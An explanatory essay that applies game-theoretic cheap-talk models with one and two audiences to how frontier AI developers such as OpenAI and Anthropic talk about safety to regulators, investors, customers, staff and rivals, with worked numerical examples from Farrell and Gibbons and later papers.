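# AI developers' safety messages to several audiences at once

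## Cheap talk and the people AI developers speak to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, repeatedly called for global AI regulation on a tour of world capitals in May and June 2023. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) reports, based on documents obtained by TIME magazine, that the company had privately asked European officials in 2022 to make the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, less strict.

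Frontier developers, such as OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They talk about safety to governments, shareholders, customers, their own staff and each other, and outsiders can check only part of what they say. OpenAI explained the EU episode by saying that it had commented on a draft because policymakers asked it to, and a company can consistently want regulation and dislike a particular clause. Still, someone who had heard only the speeches could easily have guessed wrong about what OpenAI was asking for in Brussels. Economists have studied how much such a listener should believe since the early 1980s. They call this kind of communication cheap talk, and they have a version of the theory for speakers with more than one audience.

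### The basic terms

A woman selling a used car knows whether the gearbox is failing, but the buyer does not. Economists call her the sender and the buyer the audience (or, more often, the receiver). The condition of the gearbox is the state, meaning the fact that only the sender knows. The buyer then decides whether to buy, and the decision matters to both of them. For a frontier developer, the state might be how dangerous a new model is, or how much the company really spends on precautions.

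A seller's claim that a car runs beautifully is cheap talk. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, define cheap talk as claims that are "not verifiable, not binding, and not (directly) costly". Praising the car costs the seller nothing directly, but the buyer may act on the praise in ways that cost the seller a good deal.

Suppose the seller instead offers to pay for any repair in the first year, which is a costly signal. She expects to pay more under such a warranty if the gearbox is failing than if it is sound, so the buyer can infer something about the gearbox from the offer. The classic case, which Sobel (2007), in *Signaling Games*, takes from the economist Michael Spence, is education. If able people find it easier to get a degree, employers can infer ability from the degree. Both signals are informative because they are more costly for some senders than for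 others. Signaling through education is also wasteful, because in the standard model everyone but the least able worker gets more education than she would if employers could see ability directly.

A verifiable statement is one that the sender can prove, so she can stay silent but cannot lie. Sobel's example is a pianist with a piano in the room. She can prove by playing that she is at least as good as she sounds, but not that she is no better, since she might be playing badly on purpose. When proof is available, others can draw conclusions from silence. The best pianist has every reason to play. The next best then has reason to play too, because otherwise people will rank her with the weaker ones, and so on down the line.

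The pianist's asymmetry also applies to AI. A developer can prove that a model is able to write working attack code by having it write some, but no demonstration can prove that the model is unable to, because the testers may have asked badly. This is awkward because a worried regulator usually wants to know what a model can't do.

An exchange is in equilibrium when nobody gains by changing what they do, given what the others are doing. In a separating equilibrium, the sender says different things in different states, so the audience learns the truth. For example, if only diners with a nut allergy tell the waiter they have one, the kitchen can rely on what they say. In a pooling equilibrium, the sender's words do not depend on the state, so the audience ignores them. If every job applicant claims to work hard, the employer keeps the belief she already had. Many real exchanges fall between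 the two, with the sender distinguishing some states but not others.

### Why free words can inform

A rational listener can learn something from talk even when talk is free. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the opposite conclusion a verbal confusion and illustrate this with a hiring example. Rayco, a firm, has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and does not know whether Sally is able. If she is able, she would enjoy the demanding job and be bored in the other. If she is less able, she would be miserable in the demanding job. Rayco wants the same match she does, so Sally tells Rayco her ability and Rayco believes her, because a lie would put her in the wrong job.

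If instead the demanding job pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, Sally wants that job whatever her ability. She will claim to be able either way, so Rayco learns nothing. In Farrell and Rabin's numerical example, Rayco starts with even odds that she is able. It gains 3 from putting a less able Sally in the easy job but only 1 from putting an able Sally in the demanding job, so it gives her the easy job regardless of what she says. An able Sally loses by this, and cheap talk cannot help her.

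Farrell and Rabin call a claim self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it when, and only when, it is true. A developer's claim to a customer that "our model is safe" is not self-signaling, since the developer would like the customer to believe it whether or not it is true. In the lecture slides *Cheap Talk* (2007), Sobel concludes more generally that cheap talk about quality cannot work if every kind of sender wants the same response.

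Most relationships are less clear-cut than either version of Sally's. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out the intermediate case. The state is a point on a scale. Sender and audience both want the audience's action to rise with it, but the sender always wants the action a bit further in one direction than the audience does. Precise claims cannot survive this. The sender would shade the number, the audience would correct for the shading, and the sender would shade it more. Vague claims can survive: the sender reports, in effect, only which of a few ranges the state falls in. The closer the two sides' interests, the more ranges there can be. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof and repaired them; the theorem stands.)

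An example using the standard cheap talk model shows why vagueness helps. Suppose the danger of an AI model is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. A regulator chooses how strict to be on the same scale and wants strictness to equal danger. The developer wants strictness to be 0.1 lower, and each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from its own ideal. The developer can call the danger "moderate", which both sides take to mean anything up to 0.7, or "severe", which they take to mean anything higher. The regulator then sets strictness at the middle of the range, which is 0.35 for "moderate" and 0.85 for "severe".

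A developer whose model is at 0.75 would like strictness of 0.65. Saying "severe" would bring 0.85, while saying "moderate" would bring 0.35, which is further from what it wants. So it truthfully says "severe", even though it wants lighter rules than the regulator does. When the strictness the two prefer differs by 0.1, as here, this kind of talk can support at most two grades. A gap of 0.05 allows three. A gap of 0.25 or more allows only one, so the regulator does best to ignore the developer.

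Vague safety language therefore need not be a sign of bad faith, since it may be all that a speaker can credibly offer to people who have reason to discount anything more exact. But it may also be empty, and listeners often cannot tell which from the wording alone.

Cheap-talk models always have an equilibrium in which the audience ignores everything and the sender, knowing this, babbles, whatever the interests involved. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd where interests coincide, and they are surely right about ordinary life. People who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Farrell and Rabin also note that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. Farrell and Gibbons deliberately leave reputation out of their model. A company that must face the same officials again next year has more reason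 to be truthful than the sender in these models, though how much more is an empirical question.

Much safety talk concerns what a company will do, and Farrell and Rabin add a further test for such promises. A promise is self-committing if the speaker has reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. Telling a friend you hope to dine with "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes this test, but a promise to work hard on a joint project may fail it. In their version, two hard workers get 7 each and two slackers get 6 each. If only one works hard, the worker gets 5 and the slacker gets 8. Each does better by slacking whatever the other does, so neither has reason to believe the other's promise to work hard.

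Voluntary safety commitments resemble the joint project. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) recounts that in 2023 the White House secured eight such commitments from 15 leading AI companies, covering product safety, security and public trust. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes how, when one laboratory weakens its standards, others face market incentives to follow. The analogy is imperfect, because a company may gain customers or recruits by keeping its word. But if it would gain more by breaking its promise, its sincerity when it made the promise will not offset that incentive.

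### Five audiences

A frontier developer has at least five audiences that can act on what they hear. The column on what the developer wants is inferred from ordinary commercial interest and simplifies a good deal. For example, some developers do want binding rules, particularly rules that also bind their rivals.

| Audience | What it can do | What the developer wants it to do | Belief that would bring this about |
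|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators | Require licences or tests, impose fines, or leave the company alone | Impose light duties, or duties that fall equally on rivals | The models are manageable and the company's own precautions are adequate |
| Investors | Buy shares, lend, or stay away | Provide capital on good terms | The models are powerful, and neither accidents nor new laws will stop their spread |
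| Customers | Buy, entrust the model with sensitive work, or switch supplier | Buy more and entrust more | The models are capable, secure and well behaved |
| Employees | Join, stay, resign, or speak out | Join and stay | The company takes the dangers seriously and would give up money to avoid them |
| Rivals | Match the developer's precautions, or drop their own and race | Match them | The danger is real and the developer will keep its own side of the bargain |

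On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed its S-1, the document that an American company must register before it first sells shares to the public. The risks it lists include losing key staff and an accident anywhere in the industry that brings public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* also mentions damage to the brand if the company manages safety badly, and the chance that other developers will not adopt similar safety measures. Anthropic was therefore telling investors how its employees, the public, regulators and other developers might hurt the company.

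Some of these audiences, most clearly investors and regulators, want to hear opposite things. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that the value of such a company, which in Anthropic's case may top $1 trillion, depends on the continued spread of a technology that its own developers say could cause worldwide harm. If a developer tells investors how powerful its models are, it gives regulators a reason to restrict them. If it tells regulators that the models are too ordinary for special rules, investors may wonder what they are paying for. Calling the models "powerful and under control" would please both, but a developer would want to say that whether or not it was true, so listeners learn little from the claim alone.

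Employees and investors can also want different messages. People who joined a company for its mission want to hear that it would give up revenue for safety, while shareholders may not. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, so that the company will sound as normal as possible. He also calls most of any S-1 boilerplate, so the conventions of the form might explain some of the flat tone.

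A third, less often noticed conflict is between persuading rivals and reassuring customers. To persuade a rival to slow down, a developer has to argue that models of this class are dangerous, but a bank deciding whether to let one into its systems can hear that argument too. Conflicts like these do not always make a speaker less believable. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a firm wants its bond raters to think it is rich and its union to think it is poor, and both may believe it more readily when it addresses them together.

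### Which safety statements are cheap

When a company declares in a blog post that it puts safety first, the declaration is cheap talk in the strict sense, because it costs the company nothing to publish and readers have no way to check it. A post can also contain information that readers can check, such as test results detailed enough for someone else to rerun the test, and a careful reader will treat that information differently from the declaration.

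A signed S-1 differs from cheap talk because investors can sue over false statements and omissions. It is closer to a variant of Crawford and Sobel's model that the economist Navin Kartik has studied and Sobel's slides summarise, in which a bigger lie is worse for the sender. But leaving out a risk that later comes true is dangerous for the company, while adding one more risk to the list does it almost no harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, quotes Anthropic's warning to investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The legal setting makes that warning weaker evidence than it first appears, and would make a reassurance in the same document stronger evidence. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Even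 so, Anthropic's list is long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

Observers can learn from an AI developer's political donation which laws the company wants, but hardly anything about how safe its models are. A donation resembles a costly signal because it costs money. However, the same donation costs a careful developer as much as a careless one, so observers can use it to tell them apart only if one of them gains more from the result.

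Delaying a release is the strongest of these examples. *Decoding Intentions*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute at Georgetown University, applies the theory of costly signals to AI. It counts a signal as credible if backing down would hurt the sender politically, reputationally or financially. One of its cases is Anthropic, which held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released something similarly capable. Anthropic gave up revenue and a head start, and a company that cared only about those would have had no reason to wait. But outsiders cannot tell a delay for safety from a delay because the product was not ready. The company loses sales in both cases, and its stated reason is still cheap talk. The paper acknowledges that signals can be noisy and can confuse some audiences. A delay could well do so, since the same announcement may reassure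 an employee and alarm an investor.

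## The two-audience model

Farrell and Gibbons asked whether a public claim is always more credible than a private one. They started from puzzles such as why people announce engagements in public but write letters of recommendation in private. They used a small model, with two possible states, two audiences, and two actions for each audience, to show why public claims are not always more credible.

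### The set-up

The sender knows which state is true, while the audiences know only how likely each state is. Each audience then picks an action, and its best choice is action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2. This rules out an audience with one action that is best in both states. The sender could ignore such an audience, leaving the single-audience case that Crawford and Sobel had already worked out.

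One of Farrell and Gibbons's examples is a firm that talks to the capital market and to a rival thinking of entering its business. Suppose the firm sells in the north and in the south, and only the firm knows which market is about to grow. Investors are deciding which region's expansion to finance, and the rival is deciding which region to enter. Both want to pick the region that will grow. The firm wants the investors to pick that region and the rival to pick the other one. The firm's payoffs are as follows.

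| | North will grow (state 1) | South will grow (state 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Investors finance the north | 5 | 0 |
| Investors finance the south | 0 | 4 |
| Rival enters the north | −2 | 0 |
| Rival enters the south | 0 | −1 |

The firm's total payoff is what it gets from the investors plus what it gets from the rival. The firm's preferred message depends on the difference between its payoffs from two outcomes in the same state, so for convenience Farrell and Gibbons set the payoff to zero when an audience gets the state wrong. The payoff when the audience gets it right then equals the difference. If the north will grow, the 5 means that the firm is 5 better off when investors finance the north than when they finance the south, and the −2 means that it is 2 worse off when the rival enters the north than when it enters the south.

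In their notation, v1 and v2 are the sender's gains when the first audience acts on the truth in states 1 and 2, and w1 and w2 are the sender's gains when the second audience does. Here the investors are the first audience and the rival is the second, so v = (5, 4) and w = (−2, −1). The firm's words do not directly affect anyone's payoff, so they are cheap talk.

### When honest talk is possible

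We first consider a private meeting between the firm and its investors, and assume for now that the investors believe whatever they hear. If the north will grow, the firm gets 5 by saying so and 0 by naming the south. If the south will grow, it gets 4 by saying so and 0 by naming the north. The firm therefore tells the truth in both states, so the investors are right to believe it, and this is a separating equilibrium. More generally, the firm gets v1 or v2 by telling the truth and 0 by lying, so honest private talk with the investors is possible exactly when v1 and v2 are both at least 0.

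By the same reasoning, honest private talk with the rival is possible exactly when w1 and w2 are both at least 0. In the example both are negative, so a rival that believed the firm would always end up in the wrong region. A rival that did the opposite of what it heard would also end up in the wrong region, because the firm would start naming the right one. The only equilibrium left is the pooling one, in which the rival ignores the firm.

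If just one of the numbers were negative, so that the firm wanted to mislead the rival in state 1 but not in state 2, the firm would say "south" in both states and the rival would learn nothing from the message.

In public, the firm makes one statement that both audiences hear, so a lie misleads both. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) describes the public game as the sum of the two private ones. The truth therefore brings the firm v1 + w1 in state 1 and v2 + w2 in state 2, while a lie brings 0 in either state. Honest public talk is possible exactly when both sums are at least 0.

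For the firm the sums are 5 − 2 = 3 and 4 − 1 = 3, so it is honest in public. The rival could learn nothing from the firm in a private conversation, but it can believe the public statement, because the firm cannot mislead the rival without also misleading its investors.

Farrell and Gibbons prove in their Proposition 1 that a sender who has reason to be honest with each audience in private also has reason to be honest in public, but the reverse does not hold. The first half follows because if v1, v2, w1 and w2 are all at least 0, then so are v1 + w1 and v2 + w2. The firm is a counterexample to the reverse, since it is honest in public but would not be honest with the rival in private.

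It follows that going public can never ruin two honest relationships at once. If honest public talk is impossible, at least one of the two sums is negative, so at least one of the numbers in it is negative, and the audience to whom that number belongs could not have believed the sender in private either. (This depends on there being only two states. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three states each audience can learn something in private and neither can learn anything in public.)

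### Discipline and subversion

Now suppose the rival would do much more damage in the north, so that w = (−6, −1). In state 1, telling the truth would give the firm 5 − 6 = −1, so it would rather name the south and get 0. In state 2, telling the truth still gives it 3, so it also names the south. The public statement is the same in both states, so investors and the rival ignore it.

The firm would still tell its investors the truth in a closed meeting. The only reason they learn nothing in public is that the rival is listening. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion. They use one-sided discipline for the earlier outcome, in which the investors' presence made the firm credible to the rival. Which one occurs depends on how much the firm has at stake with each audience. With v fixed at (5, 4), the investors can discipline the firm as long as w1 is at least −5 and w2 is at least −4. If either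 value is lower, the result is subversion.

In Farrell and Gibbons's version, the firm always wants to discourage entry, so the signs are slightly different. State 1 is a rich market, state 2 is a poor one, and the rival chooses whether to enter at all. The firm would mislead the rival only when the market is rich, so w might be (−2, 1). With v = (5, 4), the sums are 3 and 5, and public talk is still honest. This version assumes the firm prefers its investors to know when a market is poor, which is plausible if it expects to ask them for money again but is not true of every firm.

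Letters of recommendation are a simpler case of subversion. Suppose the writer gains 2 from letting the employer know whether the candidate is strong or weak. If the candidate also reads the letter, he gains 1 from her pleasure when she is strong and loses 3 from her anger when she is weak. Honesty then gives him a net gain of 3 if she is strong but a net loss of 1 if she is weak, so he would praise her either way, and the employer would learn nothing from the praise. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summit meetings work similarly. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, each would play to an audience at home, which might leave "only vacuous posturing".

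The most surprising result is mutual discipline, in which neither audience could believe the sender in private but both can believe him in public. For example, a firm may want to look rich to its bond raters and poor to its union. In public, overstating its wealth would hurt it with the union and understating it would hurt it with the raters, so it may do best by telling the truth.

Opposite temptations do not guarantee honesty. Let the firm be rich in state 1 and poor in state 2. Suppose a good rating is worth 5 to the firm and modest wage demands are worth 2, whatever its condition. Then v = (5, −5) and w = (−2, 2), and the sums are 3 and −3. The rating is always worth more to the firm, so it claims to be rich in both states and nobody learns anything. Honesty requires the stakes to change with the state. If the rating is worth 5 and the wage demands 2 when the firm is rich, but the rating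 is worth 2 and the wage demands 5 when it is poor, then v = (5, −2) and w = (−2, 5), and both sums are 3. The firm now cares more about its rating when rich and more about wages when poor, so it prefers to tell the truth in both states.

The same applies to Farrell and Gibbons's politician. He always wants votes, so he cannot credibly tell either his liberal or his conservative constituents in private that he sides with them. If he speaks to both groups at once, he has to choose a side, and his choice is informative only if it depends on what he really intends.

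Mutual discipline also requires that the sender prefer honesty with each audience in at least one state. If he wanted to mislead the raters in both states, the union's numbers would have to be positive in both to make up for it, and he could then have been honest with the union in private.

In full communication, the first of the remaining two cases, the sender has no reason to lie to anyone. McLean's example is friends deciding where to go for dinner. In no communication, the sender cannot be honest in private or in public, like a job applicant who calls himself reliable in his CV and in every interview. The table gives numbers for all five cases.

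| Case | v | w | Sums | Honest in private with first audience | Honest in private with second audience | Honest in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (5, 4) | (2, 1) | 7, 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-sided discipline | (5, 4) | (−2, −1) | 3, 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Subversion | (5, 4) | (−6, −1) | −1, 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Mutual discipline | (5, −2) | (−2, 5) | 3, 3 | No | No | Yes |
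| No communication | (5, −2) | (−6, 1) | −1, −1 | No | No | No |

### When the sender would rather say nothing

Even where honest talk is possible, the pooling equilibrium also exists, and the sender might prefer it.

The audiences are never worse off when the sender is credible, since knowing the state can only help them choose. With a single audience, the sender is never worse off either. Suppose the investors are the only audience and would finance the north if they heard nothing useful. If they believe the firm, it can get the same result by saying "north" or the other result by saying "south", so credibility only adds an option.

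This argument carries over to two audiences if, based only on their prior beliefs, both would act as if the same state were true. Farrell and Gibbons call such a game coherent. They show in Proposition 2 that in a coherent game the sender prefers the separating equilibrium to the pooling one, whichever state is true. The proof is the same as for one audience. Without a message, both audiences would take action 1 or both would take action 2. If they believe what the sender says, he can get them to take either pair of actions.

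In an incoherent game, prior beliefs would lead one audience to act as if in state 1 and the other as if in state 2. Both audiences can be rational, because people with the same beliefs will act differently if they fear different mistakes.

In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a boss has two candidates for a promotion, here called Ann and Beth. He knows which of them will get it, and each must decide whether to stay or take a job elsewhere. Suppose staying is worth 3 to the woman who gets the promotion, leaving is worth 1 to the woman who doesn't, and the wrong choice is worth nothing to either. If their chances are even, staying is worth 1.5 to each on average and leaving is worth 0.5, so both stay, each acting as if she will get the promotion. With these payoffs, both stay as long as Ann's chance is between a quarter and three quarters.

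Suppose the boss gains 5 by keeping the woman he will promote and 2 by keeping the other. These are the stakes in the mutual discipline case, v = (5, −2) and w = (−2, 5). He could not be honest with either woman alone, because he would tell each that the job was hers. He could be honest with both together, since naming the wrong one would drive away the person he most wants. But in either state he keeps both women if he says nothing, for a payoff of 5, and loses the other candidate if he is honest, for a payoff of 3.

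If Ann's chance were 90 percent, the game would be coherent. Beth would leave unless she heard good news, so if the boss had chosen her, he would want to tell her, and she could believe him.

Farrell and Gibbons also mention a government that is about to build a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants the residents of both to keep investing in their homes. It does best by not revealing the route.

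Proposition 3 sorts out when a sender in an incoherent game prefers silence. Suppose that silence would lead the first audience to take action 1 and the second to take action 2. In state 1, the sender then gets v1 from silence and v1 + w1 from honesty, so he prefers silence if w1 is negative. In state 2 he gets w2 from silence and v2 + w2 from honesty, so he prefers silence if v2 is negative. The rest follows from the signs:

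- Under full communication neither number is negative, so he never prefers silence.
- Under mutual discipline both can be negative, as they are for the boss, and then he prefers silence whichever state is true.
- Under one-sided discipline at most one can be negative, because the sender is honest with one of the audiences in both states. He cannot prefer silence in both states, but he may prefer it on average, before he learns which state is true.

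For example, let v = (5, 1) and w = (−4, 1), with the two states equally likely. Honesty gives the speaker 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, while silence gives him 5 and 1. Silence is better on average, so he would gladly commit to it in advance, but he would regret the commitment in state 2.

Mutual discipline lets Farrell and Gibbons's firm be honest with its raters and its union together. But if, without hearing from the firm, the raters would give it a good grade and the union would make modest demands, it already has what it wants from both and has no reason to address them.

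### Which outcome to expect

To predict the outcome of a game that has both a separating and a pooling equilibrium, an economist has to choose between them. Farrell and Gibbons used a test that Farrell had devised and later published as *Meaning and Credibility in Cheap-Talk Games* (1993). A neologism is a statement that nobody expects in a given equilibrium, but that listeners can understand because they share a language with the speaker. Lai and Lim (2018), in *Meaning and credibility in experimental cheap-talk games*, call a neologism credible when it is self-signaling, meaning that a sender wants listeners to believe it if and only if it is true. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if nobody can make a credible neologism.

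Suppose the public statements of the firm with w = (−2, −1) carry no information, and investors and the rival both choose the north by default. If the south is going to grow, the firm gets 0. It could announce that, although nobody expects it to reveal anything, the south is going to grow, and that the audience can check its reasons for saying so. If the announcement is true and the audience believes it, the firm gets 3. If the north were going to grow, the firm would get 3 by leaving everyone's beliefs unchanged and 0 by making the announcement. Only a firm telling the truth would want to make it, so listeners should believe it.

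Proposition 4 generalizes this result to any coherent game with two actions. If honest talk is possible, the separating equilibrium is neologism-proof and the pooling equilibrium is not, apart from exact ties. All three parties prefer the separating equilibrium, so none has a reason to prevent the speech. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that honest talk will happen in a coherent game whenever it is possible.

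In an incoherent game the boss does not want to make such a speech. If anything, the test works against honesty here. Suppose Ann and Beth expect him to name the winner, and he says he would rather not. He would want to say this whichever of them he had chosen, so they learn nothing from his refusal about whom he chose, as they might from a pianist's silence, and both stay.

Farrell and Rabin make the same point with an example in which Sally knows which of two jobs Rayco needs done. She would earn more as a manager who picks the job herself than as someone hired to do the right one, and Rayco would rather make her a manager than guess. There is an equilibrium in which she reveals the right job, but it requires Rayco to interpret everything she could say, including "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the two jobs, which Farrell and Rabin find ludicrous.

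A serious weakness of the test is that sometimes every equilibrium fails it. Lai and Lim note that this happens in Crawford and Sobel's leading example, which includes the case of the regulator and the developer in the previous section. Instead of calling the danger "moderate", a developer whose model is at 0.2 could unexpectedly say that it is below about 0.37. The regulator would then set strictness at about 0.18, and the developers who prefer this to the 0.35 that "moderate" brings are exactly those whose danger is below 0.37. The new statement is therefore credible, and the equilibrium with two grades fails the test. Three grades can't be an equilibrium when interests differ by that much, so no equilibrium passes. Lai and Lim nonetheless found that laboratory subjects played revealing equilibria more often when those equilibria passed the test, so it seems a reasonable guide in games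 where it does pick an outcome, such as the coherent two-audience game.

### Public or private

Farrell and Gibbons discuss the choice of forum only informally. They expect the parties in a coherent game to end up in a forum where honest talk is possible, if there is one. Under mutual discipline, the sender would speak in public. Under subversion, he would tell the truth privately to the audience that can believe him, and the other audience would learn nothing.

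They do not say what to expect under one-sided discipline, where honest talk is possible both in public and in private with one audience. The firm with w = (−2, −1) gets 3 in either state if it speaks in public. If it speaks to investors alone and the rival enters the north by default, the firm gets 3 if the north will grow and 4 if the south will. If the rival enters the south by default, the firm gets 5 if the north will grow and 3 if the south will. The firm is never worse off in private and sometimes better off, so it would speak to investors privately if it could choose. The discipline in this example benefits the rival at the firm's expense.

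This depends on the numbers, however. Suppose the rival would enter by default, and the firm always wants to keep it out, with w = (−2, 1). If the market is poor, the firm gets 4 by telling only its investors and 5 by telling everyone, because the public statement also keeps the rival away. If the market is rich, the firm gets 3 either way.

In an incoherent game, a sender who prefers to reveal nothing may choose a forum in which nobody could believe him. Farrell and Gibbons say this helps him "wear the mask". In their example, a boss might refuse to discuss a promotion at a staff meeting, where candidates could take him seriously, but talk about it freely with each candidate alone, where they could not.

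Farrell and Gibbons left open what a listener should conclude when a sender says something in private that he could have said in public. The choice itself might reveal information. McLean took up this question in a master's thesis at Central European University and found that, in the two-state model, a sender gains nothing by waiting until he knows the state before choosing the forum.

With two states, the choice between public and private talk is worth nothing to the speaker. Suppose he speaks in public in state 1 and in private in state 2. Both audiences then learn the state from his choice of forum, and he gets v1 + w1 or v2 + w2, the same as if he had been honest in public. If honest public talk is possible, he could have had this payoff anyway. If it is not, one of the sums is negative, and in that state he would do better by choosing the other forum, so the pattern would break down.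 With three states, the choice can be worth something to him.

McLean's argument assumes that both audiences see which forum the sender chooses. A rival can wonder why a firm held a closed briefing for investors only if the rival knows about the briefing, so the model doesn't cover meetings that are themselves secret. This is a significant gap, since many private conversations between companies and officials or investors become known only much later, if at all.

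### What the model leaves out

Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, but it is easy to add roughly by supposing that a sender who lies suffers a later loss, because people find him out and trust him less. In the subversion example, the firm gains only 1 by lying when the north will grow, so any reputational loss above 1 would make it honest again. Strictly speaking, this would no longer be a cheap-talk model. In this version, reputation helps most when the gain from lying is small, or when the truth comes out soon enough for the loss to matter.

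They also assume that nobody can promise side-payments that depend on the outcome, for example because outsiders cannot observe it. If such promises were possible, the investors in the same example might offer the firm a bonus of a little more than 1 for correctly naming the north. This would restore honest talk, and it would be cheap for the investors if good information is worth much more to them.

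Each audience's payoff depends only on the state and her own action, so the rival in the example doesn't care whether investors have just financed the firm's expansion in the region it means to enter. In practice that is unlikely, since a real rival might avoid a growing market because the firm was about to be well funded there. Farrell and Gibbons point out that once listeners respond to one another, more information can hurt a listener, who might prefer to be ignorant or to have others think she is.

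The restriction to two states and two actions matters more for some results than for others. If an audience has a third action, which she takes when she is uncertain, the conditions for honest talk do not change. But the analysis of who prefers what becomes much more complicated and resembles the incoherent case. With more than two states, the sender can reveal part of what he knows, and discipline and subversion become matters of degree.

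The model covers only cheap talk, so it leaves out some communication with two audiences. During the inflation of the 1970s, economists wondered why American firms were slow to adopt LIFO, an accounting convention that values the goods a firm sells at their most recent cost. Adopting it would have lowered their reported profits and therefore their taxes. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that the firms also wanted the stock market to think their profits were high. The reports were not cheap talk, because the tax bill depends on the reported figure itself and not on what the tax authority believes.

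The model's most important assumption in practice is probably that the audiences know the sender's stakes. The rival can trust the firm's public statement because it knows that the firm has 5 to lose with investors and only 2 to gain by misleading the rival. If the rival thought the gain might be 6, it could not tell whether the investors were keeping the firm honest or whether its own presence had made the firm's statement uninformative.

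## More states, mixed channels and laboratory tests

Farrell and Gibbons's model has only two states, but companies usually know things that come in degrees, such as how fast demand is growing. Goltsman and Pavlov's *How to talk to multiple audiences* (2011) adds a second audience to Crawford and Sobel's model, where the state can lie anywhere on a scale.

### A state on a scale

In the simplest version, the state is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and losses grow with the square of the distance from the ideal, as in the example of the regulator and the developer. The sender wants both audiences' actions to equal the state, while each audience wants its own action to differ from the state by a fixed amount, called its bias. The regulator in the example wanted strictness to be 0.1 higher than the developer did, so its bias was 0.1. Neither audience cares what the other does.

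In private, the sender deals with each audience separately, so she can tell an audience something only if its bias is smaller than 0.25 in either direction. In public, she behaves as if she faced a single audience whose bias is the average of the two audiences' biases.

Suppose the biases are −0.5 and 0.5, both too large for her to talk honestly with either audience in private. If both audiences believe her public message and she overstates the truth by d, their actions miss her ideal by d − 0.5 and d + 0.5. Her total loss is the sum of the squares, 2d² + 0.5, which is smallest when d is 0. She therefore tells the truth in public, which is a case of mutual discipline. If the biases are instead 0 and 0.5, she can tell the unbiased audience everything in private, but public talk conveys nothing because the average bias is 0.25, a case of subversion.

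For the sender, private talk is at least as good as public talk when the average bias is large. Public talk is better when the average bias is small and the audiences' biases are strongly opposed. When the biases are small and similar, either can be better. When one audience agrees with the sender completely and the other has a bias between 0.25 and 0.5, public talk gives the biased audience some information but gives the other audience less. By Goltsman and Pavlov's formulas, the sender is then better off with public talk only if the bias is below about 0.29.

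### Combining public and private talk

One example in the paper has biases of 0 and 0.25. Suppose a chemical company knows how hazardous a new solvent is. A customer choosing protective equipment wants exactly what the company wants, and a regulator wants to be 0.25 stricter. The table gives the company's average loss under the best private arrangement, the best public arrangement, a mixture of the two, and with a mediator. About 0.063 of each figure comes from the regulator's different preferences and would remain even if everyone knew the hazard.

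| Arrangement | What the customer learns | What the regulator learns | Company's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private only | The exact hazard | Nothing | 0.146 |
| Public only | Whether the hazard is above 0.75 | The same | 0.135 |
| Public and private | Whether it is above 0.73, and if so the exact figure | Whether it is above 0.73 | 0.129 |
| Neutral mediator | The exact hazard | A recommendation that is sometimes a false alarm | 0.125 |

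In the mixed arrangement, the company announces publicly whether the hazard is low or high, and privately gives the customer the exact figure only if the hazard is high. The public announcement prevents the company from telling the customer that the hazard is high while telling the regulator that it is low. A "high" announcement leads to strict regulation, but the company is more willing to make it because being able to give the customer the exact figure partly makes up for that regulation.

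This equilibrium requires the company to withhold information from a customer who wants the same outcome it does. If it told the customer everything in both cases, the public announcement would matter only to the regulator, whose bias is too large for honest talk. But once the company has announced "low", it and the customer would both gain from talking privately. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that one may find such an equilibrium unnatural for this reason. The mixture also lowers the company's loss by only about 4 percent compared with public talk.

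A mediator hears the company's report in secret and privately recommends an action to each audience. In this example, the best rule gives the customer the exact figure. It recommends a strictness of 1 to the regulator if the hazard is above 0.83, and otherwise recommends 0.67 with probability 0.9 and 1 with probability 0.1. If the regulator knew that the hazard was above 0.83, it would choose a strictness of 1.17 (the model allows actions above 1). Because a recommendation of 1 sometimes comes when the hazard is lower, the regulator chooses 1 instead, so the company faces a milder response when it admits a severe hazard. Separate noisy channels like these are best when both biases are moderate and point the same way. When the biases point in opposite directions, the sender can gain from having both audiences hear the same thing, as in public talk.

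In another example, both audiences have a bias of 0.25, so neither public nor private talk alone conveys anything. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a firm that can meet privately with its lender but not with its many shareholders, who can see only whether a meeting takes place. The firm meets the lender only when business is very good or very bad, and tells the lender which, so the meeting itself gives the shareholders some information. A firm whose business is middling might want the lender to think things are worse than they are. But the shareholders would see the meeting and, because very good news is the more likely reason for it, would act as if business were excellent, which the firm does not want.

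### Three states

In McLean's extension to three states and three actions, a sender may be able to inform each audience in private but neither audience in public. She calls this mutual subversion.

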